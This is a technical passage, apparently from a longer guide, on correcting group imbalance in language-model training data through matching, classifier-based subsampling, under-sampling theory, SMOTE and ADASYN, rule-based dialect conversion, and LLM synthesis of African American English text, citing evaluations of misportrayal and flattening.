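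Suppose A's 900 texts are split equally between health, sport and politics, while B has 60 texts on health and 40 on music. Only the health stratum contains both groups, so the method keeps 300 texts from A and 60 from B. B, the scarce group, loses 40% of its texts. Losses can be just as heavy with real data, as in a worked example on the web page *Coarsened Exact Matching*, which keeps 158 of 392 records in one group and 115 of 258 in the other.

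The developer chooses how coarse the categories are, which limits in advance how different the matched groups can be. Iacus and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage. Most older matching methods fix the number of records instead, so the developer has to check afterwards whether the groups have become more alike. With those methods, making the groups more alike on one characteristic often makes them less alike on another.

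Matching also changes the population the data describe. Iacus and colleagues accept this in causal studies if researchers state which people their result now covers. The change may not be acceptable in training data. The matched texts in the example could show whether a model treats the two groups differently when they write about health, but they no longer represent everything that either group writes.

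### Letting a classifier choose what to delete

Both methods so far require the developer to decide which characteristics matter. In *Discriminative machine learning for maximal representative subsampling*, Hauptmann, Fellenz and colleagues (2023) use a classifier to decide this instead. Their method, maximum representative subsampling (MRS), requires a second dataset that represents the population and records many of the same characteristics, though not necessarily the outcome the developer wants to predict.

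The method trains a classifier to tell which of the two datasets a record comes from. If the biased sample contains too many graduates with high incomes, the classifier will learn that such a record probably comes from that sample. The method deletes the record or records that the classifier most confidently assigns to the biased sample, then trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats these steps until the classifier does no better than guessing, which Hauptmann and colleagues define as an AUROC (the ranking score Ceccon and colleagues used) within 0.001 of 0.5. To keep the classifier from memorising where each record came from, they split the data into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

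They applied MRS to a telephone survey about psychological resilience and voting, which covered 579 adults in Mainz, a German university city. The survey had too many educated and well-paid people. With a national survey of 3,869 people as the reference, MRS kept between 119 and 171 records across ten runs. With a different national survey, it kept between 128 and 175.

The average resilience score in the Mainz survey originally differed from the national figure by 9.0%, and MRS reduced the difference to 5.8%. It could not remove the difference because hardly anyone in the Mainz survey had a very low score, and deleting records cannot add such people. A "soft" version, which repeatedly raises or lowers each record's weight by up to half instead of deleting anything, reduced the difference to 2.5%.

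Heavy losses are common when a few characteristics are badly out of line, because the method keeps deleting until even those match. Hauptmann and Kramer (2026), in *Feature-weighted maximum representative subsampling*, therefore reduce the influence of the worst-matched characteristics. If $I_i$ measures how much the classifier relies on characteristic $i$ to tell the datasets apart, that characteristic gets the weight

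$$w_i = \frac{e^{-I_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{-I_j/t}}$$

where $t$ is a setting called the temperature. At high temperatures the weights are nearly equal and the method behaves like MRS. At low temperatures it almost ignores the characteristics that differ most. On the Mainz survey, under a new stopping rule, plain MRS kept only about 78 people. The weighted version kept about 134 at a temperature of 0.025 and 436 at 0.001, but by then nearly all the weight was on sex, so the method was no longer correcting much else. The measured distance between the surveys fell as well, though its formula uses the same weights, so ignoring a mismatched characteristic is enough to lower it.

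Better representation did not produce better predictions in Hauptmann and Kramer's tests. They took eight tabular datasets, deleted 90% of the positive cases from part of each, and trained classifiers on the damaged data with and without correction. The uncorrected data ranked best on average and MRS second. For predicting income, the AUROC was 0.838 without correction, 0.837 with MRS and 0.836 with the weighted version, compared with 0.866 for a classifier trained on undamaged data. They explain that the least representative characteristics were also the best predictors of the outcome, so correcting them removed useful information.

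AUROC may also be the wrong measure for detecting a benefit, because it depends only on how a classifier ranks records, not on the threshold between positive and negative. Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) showed in *Restoring balance* that, for linear classifiers, class imbalance mainly shifts that threshold and barely affects AUROC.

### How extra records move a boundary

Deleting correct examples can improve a model. One reason follows from the finding that the effect of weighting records fades in long training. Once a network fits every record, the position of its boundary depends on which records lie nearest to it, not on their weights. Deleting records can change which ones lie nearest, and so can move the boundary.

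*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) explains the effect for maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training records on either side. In a one-dimensional example, a single number describes each text. Negative texts follow a bell curve centred on −4 and positive texts one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier puts its cut-off halfway between the highest negative text and the lowest positive one. Since the two curves have the same shape, the cut-off that treats both classes equally is 0.

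The more texts a class has, the further its most extreme text is likely to lie from the centre. If values follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the centre, and the highest of 900 is about 3.2 above it.

| Negative texts | Positive texts | Highest negative | Lowest positive | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 100 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

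(These are averages, and individual samples will vary.)

The larger class pushes the cut-off towards the smaller one simply because it has more chances to produce an extreme text. A cut-off of 0.35 misclassifies about four times the share of positive texts that a cut-off of 0 does, although both shares are tiny in such an easy example. With $p$ records in the larger class and $m$ in the smaller, the shift is roughly $\frac{1}{2}(\sqrt{2\ln p} - \sqrt{2\ln m})$ standard deviations. If the values have a hard limit instead of a tail, as when they are spread evenly between two endpoints, extra records hardly extend the range. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that deleting records from the larger class then brings no advantage and can give slightly worse results.

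When the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, the decision boundary tilts instead of shifting. Suppose most favourable reviews come from group A and most unfavourable ones from group B. The extreme records that determine the boundary then come mostly from those two combinations, so the classifier learns to treat signs of group membership as evidence of the verdict. Making the four combinations of group and verdict equal in size removes the tilt.

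The proofs assume a linear classifier, training data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly, and groups whose distributions have the same shape. Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested neural networks on two sets of photographs. In Waterbirds the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88%. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. Worst-group accuracy rose from 36% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. However, they first trained the networks on all the photographs, including those later deleted for balance, and then retrained only the last layer on the balanced subset.

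Later experiments cast doubt on whether the theory explains such gains. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that a retrained last layer was still far from the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of training steps. The distance from the boundary to a group's nearest records also poorly predicted accuracy on that group. They confirmed that the group shares in the retraining data largely determine worst-group accuracy. But on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

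### When the smaller group limits every method

Deleting records from the dominant group would also do little harm if those records contained little information about the smaller group. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) proved that this can happen and gave the conditions under which it does.

In this setting, a method is trained on $n_{\text{maj}}$ records from a majority group and $n_{\text{min}}$ from a minority group, then tested on a population split equally between the two. Each record has one feature $x$ between 0 and 1 and one of two labels. The groups differ in which values of $x$ are common, but the probability of each label given $x$ is the same in both and changes only gradually with $x$. The overlap $\tau$ between the groups is 1 if their values of $x$ have the same distribution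 and 0 if they have no values in common.

The theorem concerns excess risk, which is a method's error rate minus the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. For every method, there is some case that fits these assumptions in which the excess risk is at least

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\text{min}}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}$$

In the running example, the expression in brackets is $200 + 800\tau$. It equals 200 when the groups have nothing in common, however many texts A has. It rises to 280 at an overlap of 0.1 and to 1,000 when the groups are identical, so majority records lower the limit only to the extent that the groups overlap.

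Chatterji and colleagues then showed that a simple method comes close to this limit. It deletes majority records until the groups are equal, divides the range of $x$ into about $n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$ intervals, and predicts the more common label in each. Its excess risk is at most a constant times $1/n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$. When $\tau$ is well below $n_{\text{min}}/n_{\text{maj}}$ (0.11 in the example), no method can guarantee an improvement of more than a constant factor. At higher overlaps, methods that keep the majority records may do better. They also proved a similar limit, without the exception for overlap, for data in which records with a particular label are scarce.

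The theorem describes how fast errors can fall as data grow, not how large they will be. For 200 records, the formula gives less than a tenth of a percentage point. It also describes the worst case that fits the assumptions, and real data may have extra structure that a method could exploit. For example, text from two groups usually shares much of its vocabulary and grammar. But the theorem for groups assumes that the same features imply the same label probabilities in both, so it does not cover groups that use "sick" in opposite senses, where A's texts could be misleading about B.

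In a test with photographs, Chatterji and colleagues began with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and weighted the training loss to correct the imbalance. Adding more dogs raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while adding more cats did little or even lowered it. They also collected published results for worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets:

| | Best alternative | Under-sampling |
|---|---|---|
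| CelebA (photographs) | 86.9% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds (photographs) | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| CivilComments (text) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 78.0% | 68.9% |

Under-sampling CelebA discards 97% of the photographs, yet the score is within the margin of error of the best alternative. On MultiNLI, under-sampling lowers the score by nine points. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and the groups depend on whether the second sentence contains a negation. Sentences with and without negations probably have a lot in common, in which case the discarded pairs would have been useful for both groups. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. Neither text dataset groups texts by author.

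### Deleting some records and repeating others

A developer could avoid deletion by showing the model the scarce records more often, but this can fail over a long training run. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of balancing the labels in a dataset: deleting records with the common label, sampling records with the rare label more often, and giving those rare-label records more weight in the loss. They trained image models on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on CivilComments, until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly.

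On CelebA and CivilComments, models trained with repeated sampling or weighting became less accurate on their worst group as training went on, until they did no better than models trained without correction. LaBonte and colleagues think the models memorised the few members of the rarest group, such as blond men, because those records were repeated so often or weighted so heavily. Deleting records from the larger groups avoided this decline. Stopping training early also seemed to prevent it, and LaBonte and colleagues had trained on CelebA for about three times as long as is standard.

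Deleting by label can harm a small group, however. In the running example, if one text in five is a complaint in each group, the data contain 200 complaints and 800 other texts, 80 of them from group B. Deleting 600 of the 800 at random equalises the label counts but leaves only about 20 of group B's 80. LaBonte and colleagues saw this on Waterbirds, where deleting landbirds also removed most of the rare photographs of landbirds against water.

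Deletion can be combined with sampling the smaller group more often. If group A has 900 texts and group B has 100, a developer who wants them to have equal influence could delete A's texts down to 300, then sample the two groups equally often. Each text from B would then appear three times as often as each text from A, instead of nine times without deletion. LaBonte and colleagues used this mixture to balance labels instead of groups. It gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%, after deletion to a ratio of 2 to 1) and on CivilComments (77.6%, at 3 to 1), but plain deletion remained best on CelebA, at 74.1%. They chose the ratio by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is kept apart from both the training data and the test data. That requires group labels, but choosing the ratio by accuracy on the worse-classified label led to the same choices. Loffredo and colleagues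 found in a theoretical analysis that, for linear classifiers on classes of unequal size, a mixture of deletion and added records beat either alone.

Another compromise is to train the network on all the data and delete records only when training the last layer, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did in their experiments. Hill and colleagues found that the collapse did not occur in this layer. However, in the case described earlier, where the smaller class is 20% of the data and the last layer has five records per input, equalising the classes leaves only two. Stromberg and colleagues calculated that deletion then gives higher error than well-chosen weights, and that its disadvantage grows as records become scarcer.

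### Recent tests on language models

Results for newer language models are mixed, and most concern imbalance between labels rather than between groups of people. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Multi-Language Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) compares models trained to detect insecure code using either the original data or a balanced subset. Training on the subset raised F1 for Python and Java. For JavaScript, F1 rose for three models and fell for two with instruction tuning, and fell for four out of five when the models were trained as classifiers.

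Copying scarce records can be much worse. *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025) describes small language models that learned to estimate people's health from data such as wearable-device readings. Duplicating records until all labels were equally common cut one model's accuracy at predicting fatigue from 63.2% to 0.7%, and another's from 49.1% to 4.4%. Each training batch in that experiment contained only one label, which is unusual and may have contributed to the failure.

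*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites more encouraging work from 2024, in which pretrained models were significantly more robust when they learned a task from a small balanced dataset than from a large imbalanced one. A pretrained model already has a general command of language, so it may need fewer examples of the task and lose less when a developer deletes some.

When results are compared before and after under-sampling, it is hard to tell whether a change comes from the groups' new shares of the data or from the smaller dataset. *Not Safe for All* (2026), on safety filters for image generators, separates the two effects by varying the ratio of standard American English to dialect in the training data while keeping the total number of texts the same. This requires spare dialect texts, and the paper describes collecting balanced safety data for marginalised dialects as practically infeasible.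 A developer who under-samples has no spare texts and must accept a smaller dataset.

### Levelling down

Under-sampling always removes information about the larger group, but any benefit to the smaller group depends on the mechanisms described above. It can therefore narrow a gap by making the model worse for the better-served group without improving it for the other, which is called levelling down. The model in the earlier table found 80% of complaints in group A and 50% in group B. Suppose that after under-sampling it finds 60% in A and still 50% in B. The equal opportunity gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, but the model misses 28 more of A's 140 complaints and finds no more of B's than before.

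The largest group in a dataset is not always the one that models serve best. *FairLLaVA* (2026) examined AI assistants that describe chest X-rays. White patients were the largest racial group in one of its datasets, but none of the baseline models did best on them. Results were almost always best for Black patients, who had less than half as many records. Deleting white patients' records to equalise the counts would remove data from a group on which the models already did worse.

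Strict egalitarianism, the view that justice is only a matter of equality, implies that a world in which everyone is equally badly off is better than one in which some people are better off than others. Philosophers have long raised this objection, known as levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that machine-learning researchers have adopted strict egalitarianism by default, because a smaller gap between groups scores better on their usual measures however it comes about, and that this causes avoidable harm.

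A defender of equality can reply that levelling down makes things better in one respect without making them better overall. The philosopher Campbell Brown, whom the paper cites, has argued that those who press the objection must first explain what "better in a respect" means. A loss for one group also sometimes helps another. If staff can answer only a fixed number of complaints, a model that finds fewer complaints from group A may leave more time for those from group B. Group B's complaints then get more attention, which a developer can measure.

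In the CelebA result, accuracy on the worst group rose by 47 points while average accuracy fell by 4, so this was not levelling down. Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the errors harm the people concerned. The size of the gap between groups doesn't show whether levelling down has occurred, so a developer needs to compare each group's results before and after the correction.

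## Synthesising data for under-represented groups

Synthesis reaches the target shares by adding artificial records to the smaller group. If the developer in the running example keeps all 900 texts from group A and wants them to make up 70% of the data, the dataset must hold about 1,286 texts. Group B must supply 386 of these, so the developer adds 286 synthetic texts to its 100 real ones. Making the groups equal in size would take 800 synthetic texts. Either way, most of what the model learns about group B comes from synthetic text, so it matters how closely that text resembles real text from the group. Generator error is the difference between the distribution of synthetic records and that of real records from the same cell.

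### Duplication

The simplest synthetic record is a copy. To reach 386 texts, the developer could include 86 of B's texts four times each and the other 14 three times each. This has much the same effect as weighting, and neither adds information about group B.

The main danger is overfitting, which Li and colleagues saw when they repeated a small set of Romanian sentences too often. In *SMOTE* (2002), Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues explain one way this happens in decision trees. A decision tree sorts records through a series of tests on their features, which divides the space of possible records into boxes. When several copies of a rare record sit at the same point, the tree can classify them all correctly with a tiny box around that point, without learning anything about the space nearby, where new records of the same kind are likely to fall. In a mammography dataset with 260 calcifications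 among 11,183 records, heavy duplication produced much larger trees than the method Chawla and colleagues proposed, and the larger trees recognised fewer of the calcifications kept out of training.

### SMOTE

Their method, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE), places new records between existing ones. It requires records that consist of numbers, and works as follows:

1. Pick a record $x$ from the smaller group.
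2. Find its five nearest neighbours within that group, and pick one of them, $x'$, at random.
3. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and add a new record at $x + u(x' - x)$.

Chawla and colleagues give the example of a record at (6, 4) with a neighbour at (4, 3). The difference between them is (−2, −1). If $u$ is 0.5, the new record is at (5, 3.5), and if $u$ is 0.2, it is at (5.6, 3.8). Whatever the value of $u$, the new record lies on the straight line between the two old ones. (The paper's pseudo-code draws a separate $u$ for each feature, which would scatter new records over a rectangle, but its text describes a line.)

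SMOTE gives each new record the label that its two parent records share. A point halfway between a complaint and a compliment has no obvious label, so a developer who wants more records from group B should run SMOTE separately for each label within that group.

SMOTE assumes that points between two members of a group also belong to the group. This can fail if the group has separate clusters. If group B consisted of students aged about 20 and pensioners aged about 70, with few records of either, a student's five nearest neighbours might include a pensioner, and SMOTE could then generate records of people aged about 45. Interpolation also makes a group look more uniform than it is. If SMOTE paired members at random, the variance of each feature in the synthetic records would be two-thirds of its true value, since the average of $(1-u)^2 + u^2$ is 2/3 for $u$ uniform between 0 and 1. Choosing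 a near neighbour reduces this shrinkage, but it also makes the new record more like a copy of an existing one.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, review later research on SMOTE, which 34,416 works had cited by November 2026. They describe a proof that SMOTE with its default settings gets closer to copying the original records as the number of records grows, and that it places hardly any points near the edges of a group's range. They also conclude that much of its measured benefit can be had more easily by moving the classifier's threshold.

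Adding records can also distort a model's probabilities if it changes how common each label is. Suppose one in five of group B's texts is a complaint, and the developer adds synthetic complaints until half are. This quadruples the odds of a complaint, so when the true probability that a text is a complaint is 20%, the model will estimate about 50%. Intharah and colleagues consider such distortion the best-documented problem with SMOTE. The developer can avoid it by keeping the labels in their original proportions, so about 57 of the 286 new texts should be complaints.

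### ADASYN

Plain SMOTE makes the same number of new points from every record. Adaptive Synthetic Sampling (ADASYN) makes more from records that are hard to classify. *Data Balancing Strategies* sets out the calculation. For each record $i$ in the smaller group, the method finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in the whole dataset and counts how many of them, $\Delta_i$, belong to the larger group. If the developer wants $G$ new records in total, the number made from record $i$ is

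$$g_i = G \cdot \frac{\Delta_i / k}{\sum_j \Delta_j / k}$$

Suppose a developer wants 12 new records based on three existing ones. The first record has four of its five nearest neighbours in the larger group, the second has two and the third has none. The method makes eight new records from the first, four from the second and none from the third. It then places each new record by interpolation, as SMOTE does.

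ADASYN concentrates the new records near the boundary between the groups, where classification is hardest. But a record may be surrounded by the other group because somebody labelled it wrongly, and ADASYN then creates more records with the same wrong label. For example, if software had wrongly assigned some of A's texts to B, ADASYN would make the most new records from those texts.

### Why interpolation does not produce text

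A language model can convert a text into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents the text as a point in space. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A developer can then interpolate between the embeddings of two texts from group B.

Interpolating between two sentence embeddings produces another list of numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. Ordinary embedding models cannot turn the list back into words. A developer could train a second model to do this, but it might turn the point halfway between "my refund never came" and "the driver was rude" into either complaint, a muddle of both, or something else. Interpolating word counts is no better, because the new record would contain half an occurrence of "refund" and no word order.

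Some tasks need only synthetic embeddings, not text. *Synthetic Feature Augmentation Improves Generalization Performance of Language Models* (2025) applies SMOTE and ADASYN to embeddings and trains a classifier directly on the new points. But these points can't be used to train a language model to read or write text, and nobody can look at one and judge whether a member of group B might have written it. Embeddings also have many dimensions, and Intharah and colleagues cite research finding that SMOTE does little to correct most classifiers' bias towards the larger class in high-dimensional data.

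### Making new texts

Developers who need actual text have several methods to choose from. The methods draw on very different amounts of real information about the group.

| Method | Starting material | Real information about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase and back-translation | B's texts | Topics and opinions in those texts, and some of the wording |
| Swapping group terms | Any texts that mention a group | None, apart from the terms themselves |
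| Rule-based dialect conversion | Usually A's texts | Linguists' descriptions of B's grammar |
| Generation from examples | Some of B's texts and a language model | The examples, plus whatever the model has already learned about B |
| Generation from a persona | A description of a writer and a language model | Only what the model has already learned about B |

In paraphrasing, a language model rewords each of group B's texts. In back-translation, software translates a text into another language, such as German, and then back into English, which usually changes some of the wording. Both methods start from texts that members of group B wrote, so the new texts keep the original subjects and most of the opinions. They are less likely to keep the group's way of writing, because rewording and translation software tends to produce standard English. A review that uses "sick" as praise could even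 become one about illness while keeping its original label.

Swapping group terms is more limited. The developer replaces "he" with "she", or one religion with another, and keeps the rest of the sentence. This can teach a toxicity classifier that mentioning a group isn't an insult. It doesn't help represent a group whose members write differently, because the swapped sentence keeps the original writer's style.

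### Converting dialect by rule

Rules can change the style of a text without changing its content. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) uses 189 rules to convert standard American English into 50 other varieties. The rules come from eWAVE, an atlas in which 87 linguists recorded the grammatical features of varieties of English and how common each feature is. One rule, for example, turns "he speaks English" into "he speak English". The system analyses the grammar of a sentence to find where a rule could apply. It then applies the rule every time if the atlas lists the feature as obligatory in the chosen dialect, 30% of the time if the feature is rare, and 60% if it is in between.

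The rules don't change a text's meaning, so a converted text can keep its original label. A developer could convert 286 of A's texts without using any of B's. All the information about group B would then come from the atlas, and the texts would still have A's subjects and opinions.

Ziems and colleagues asked 72 speakers of ten dialects to mark mistakes in about 19,000 converted sentences. Of the 92 rules they checked, 74 were right more than 95% of the time, and all were right at least 81% of the time. But small error rates add up when several rules apply to the same sentence. If eight rules are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all eight are right only 66% of the time. In a separate exercise, speakers accepted 83% of converted questions in Chicano English but only 66% in Indian English, which differs from standard English in more ways. The panel had only one speaker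 of urban African American English.

African American English, which some papers call African American Vernacular English (AAVE), comprises the rule-governed varieties of English that many Black Americans use. Ziems and colleagues' conversions into this dialect also suggest how much back-translation could lose. When they gave converted sentences to a translation model, its BLEU score for English to German fell from 39.6 to 30.5, so the first of back-translation's two translations was already worse.

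Training on converted text made a question-answering model more accurate on dialect questions. For Indian English, this held even on questions that speakers had checked and corrected. But those questions began as output from the same conversion rules, so they are an easier test than questions written from scratch by speakers.

The rules cover grammar but not vocabulary, so they would not turn "great" into "sick", because too few dialects have enough recorded text to show which words their speakers prefer. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) found that language models did worse on reasoning problems after rules had added features of African American English, and much worse still when people had rewritten the problems in the dialect. Even the heaviest use of the rules did not lower performance as much as the human rewriting did, which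 suggests that the rules leave something out.

### Generating text with a language model

A language model can write new texts from scratch. The developer might show it ten of group B's complaints and ask for more like them, or train it further on all 100.

A generator that learns about group B only from these 100 texts will copy their flaws. If 20 have the wrong label and the generator keeps the same proportion, about 57 of the 286 new texts will be mislabelled. If all 100 came from one student forum, all 386 texts will be in that forum's style. The generator also cannot supply what the sample missed by chance. An expression that 2% of B's writers use has a 13% chance of appearing in none of the 100 texts ($0.98^{100}$).

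A pretrained model can fill some of these gaps because it was trained on a vast amount of other text. It may produce expressions that none of the 100 texts contain, and it may cover topics that older members of the group write about. This is an advantage over weighting and SMOTE, which use only the collected records. But the developer can't tell which parts of a new text come from the examples and which come from the model's earlier training data. That data contains little African American English, and it includes what outsiders have written about the group, including stereotypes.

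With a persona, the developer describes a writer, for instance a 60-year-old Black woman from Atlanta, and asks a model for a text by her. All the information comes from the model's earlier training, so this method can produce texts for a cell that has no real records.

### Do models write African American English faithfully?

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared text from Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini with text from people. The human text came from 272 transcribed interviews in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) and 110,000 randomly selected tweets from TwitterAAE, a collection of tweets likely to be in the dialect. Dunlap and McCoy asked each model for 1,000 interviews in the role of an African American man or woman from a particular city, and for 750 batches of 250 tweets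 in the dialect.

Software then counted seven grammatical features, including "ain't", habitual "be" and negative concord. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, as in "he be doing too much". Negative concord uses several negative words for a single negation, as in "I don't never have no problems". The table shows how often each feature appeared per 10,000 sentences.

| | People | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o-mini |
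|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interviews** | | | | |
| Habitual "be" | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Negative concord | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |
| "Ain't" | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |
| **Tweets** | | | | |
| Habitual "be" | 44.1 | 35.8 | 4.3 | 87.9 |
| Negative concord | 249.8 | 71.7 | 267.3 | 205.0 |
| "Ain't" | 242.3 | 201.8 | 880.5 | 116.3 |

The models used dialect features too rarely in some cases and too often in others. GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" less than half as often as people did in interviews, but twice as often as people did in tweets. Llama used "ain't" nearly four times as often as people did in tweets. These errors vary with the model, the feature and the kind of text, so a developer could not correct them with a single instruction to use more or less dialect. The models also often failed to use a feature with the subjects that people most commonly pair with it.

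Dunlap and McCoy also read ten interviews from each model and found frequent stories of absent fathers, poverty and violent neighbourhoods, with basketball or the army as the way out. Many of the stories were very similar. A classifier trained on them might learn to associate the dialect with hardship.

Some of the differences may arise because the models wrote continuous life stories, whereas the people were answering an interviewer. The feature counts also depend on detectors that Dunlap and McCoy tested on a small set of sentences and report as at least 96% accurate. That figure is not very informative for rare features. Habitual "be" appears in about 0.3% of the human sentences, so a detector that never found it would be over 99% accurate on a typical sample.

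In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) tested whether models use the dialect without being told to. They took 100 short passages of conversation from CORAAL, choosing interviews in which the interviewer was African American and knew the speaker well, since people may shift towards standard English with strangers. The models were GPT-4.1 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which reasoned at length before answering.

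First, the models had to detect five features of the dialect. Gemini with reasoning did best, with an average F1 of 0.91 when it wrote its own instructions for the task. Without reasoning it scored 0.69, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. A classifier other researchers had built for this purpose scored 0.73.

Then each model wrote the next turn of each conversation 50 times. The instructions did not mention dialect, but the preceding turns often contained it. At least one of the five features appeared in 14% of the real next turns, compared with 7.5% of those written by GPT-4.1 mini, 7.1% by Gemini without reasoning and 5.0% by Gemini with reasoning. Gemini with reasoning was the best at detecting the dialect but used it least, so how well a model recognises a dialect is a poor guide to whether it will write in it. The human figure comes from only 100 turns and could plausibly be anywhere from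 9% to 22%. Each model also received a one-line summary of what the next turn should convey, which may have nudged it towards standard English if the summaries were in standard English.

Black Americans who judged such text were more favourable. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), they rated continuations by versions of GPT, Llama and Mixtral as highly as the human originals or higher. The ratings covered coherence, dialect features, and whether the text sounded like something a Black American might say. These results don't necessarily conflict with the feature counts, because readers judge one text at a time. A thousand texts can each be believable while together containing far too many uses of "ain't". For continuations of CORAAL interviews, the average rating for dialect features was 1.18 for GPT and 0.18 for the real speakers, which may mean the model was exaggerating.

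All of these models are small or date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. A developer would need to test the model they plan to use on the kind of text in the dataset.

### Misportrayal and flattening

Texts from different groups differ in more than grammar. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied what models say when they speak as a member of a group. They collected answers from 3,200 people and four models, including GPT-4, across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. The open-ended questions covered topics such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in America.

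One of the problems they found is what they call misportrayal. For each identity, they collected answers from people who held it and from people imitating it, and measured which set the model's answers resembled more. When asked what life is like as a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitators' in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for a non-binary person and 23 of 24 for a White person. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border.

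Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text seldom states who its author is, and a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from a sighted writer. This would explain why using a name helped in some cases. When they gave the models a typically Black name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of "Black man", the answers were usually closer to those of Black participants, though still not the same.

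The other problem is flattening, in which a model's answers vary less than those of real people with the identity it simulates. This happened with all four models on almost every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. Non-binary participants, for instance, described a range of experiences with pronouns, while the models repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored.

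Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training loss, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. But a model that minimised this loss perfectly would give unusual answers as often as its training data do, so the loss is probably not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later training that turns GPT models into well-behaved assistants also contributes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

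Flattening means that 286 synthetic texts may give a model far fewer than 286 different examples to learn from. Developers can get more variety by describing a writer's hobbies, pets and favourite food instead of race or gender. In Wang and colleagues' tests, such personas produced at least as wide a range of answers as demographic ones. But this variety doesn't make the texts more typical of group B. The tests also gave the models no real texts to imitate, so the results are stronger evidence of weakness in personas than in generation from examples.

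### What synthesis offers

Synthesis keeps every real record, including all 900 of A's texts, whereas under-sampling to the same shares deletes 667 of them. It also avoids very large weights, such as the weight of about 6 that raking gave each of the 20 texts by older writers in group B. A good generator could instead add new texts that differ from those 20 as real texts would.

Weighting and under-sampling cannot help when a cell has no records, and SMOTE has no examples to interpolate between. Rules and pretrained models can still produce texts for that cell, but these are the hardest to check because the developer has no real texts to compare them with.

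Synthetic data can sometimes protect privacy, which matters when the group label is as sensitive as race or religion, but it can also expose real records. *SMOTE and Mirrors* (2025) describes how an attacker could recover them from SMOTE's output. Each synthetic record lies on a line between two real ones, so the attacker looks for points that line up. A point where three or more such lines meet is a real record. In the paper's tests, every record recovered this way was real, and the attack found 85% of the smaller group's records on average. Common privacy checks, such as measuring how far each synthetic record is from the nearest real one, did not detect the leak.

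Stronger privacy protection requires a generator designed for it. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise while the generator is learning, so no single person's record can affect the output much. The noise tends to harm small groups most, because a pattern that appears in only a few records is hard to distinguish from one person's data.

### Checking synthetic text

Researchers often do not examine synthetic records directly. Of 71 experimental studies that Intharah and colleagues reviewed, most of which proposed new methods, only six inspected the records themselves. The others judged the records only by how well a classifier trained on them performed.

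People who speak a dialect are the obvious judges of text in it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) includes guidelines for them that a developer could adapt. Each judge reads the beginning of a real post and two continuations in random order, then chooses the one that better keeps the writer's way of talking. A separate question covers meaning and flow, so that judges don't choose a continuation just because it is in fluent standard English. The guidelines also warn about continuations that use more dialect features than a real speaker would, use them wrongly or read like mockery. Several judges are better than one, since speakers of the same dialect differ in region and age. Ziems and colleagues confirmed that their judges spoke the dialects they claimed by asking them whether sentences from linguistics journals were grammatical.

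Judges may not notice that a feature is too common across the whole collection, so the developer should also count features. Reliable counts need a lot of text. If each text had five sentences, habitual "be" would appear only about four times in the 286 synthetic texts at the rate found in human interviews, and once or twice in the 100 real texts. A larger collection such as CORAAL gives a more stable rate to compare against, but people may not speak in an interview the way they write a complaint. The developer can also measure how much the synthetic texts repeat each other. De Timmerman and colleagues did this with Self-BLEU, which scores each text by the phrases it shares with the rest, and found a lot of overlap among continuations of the same conversation.

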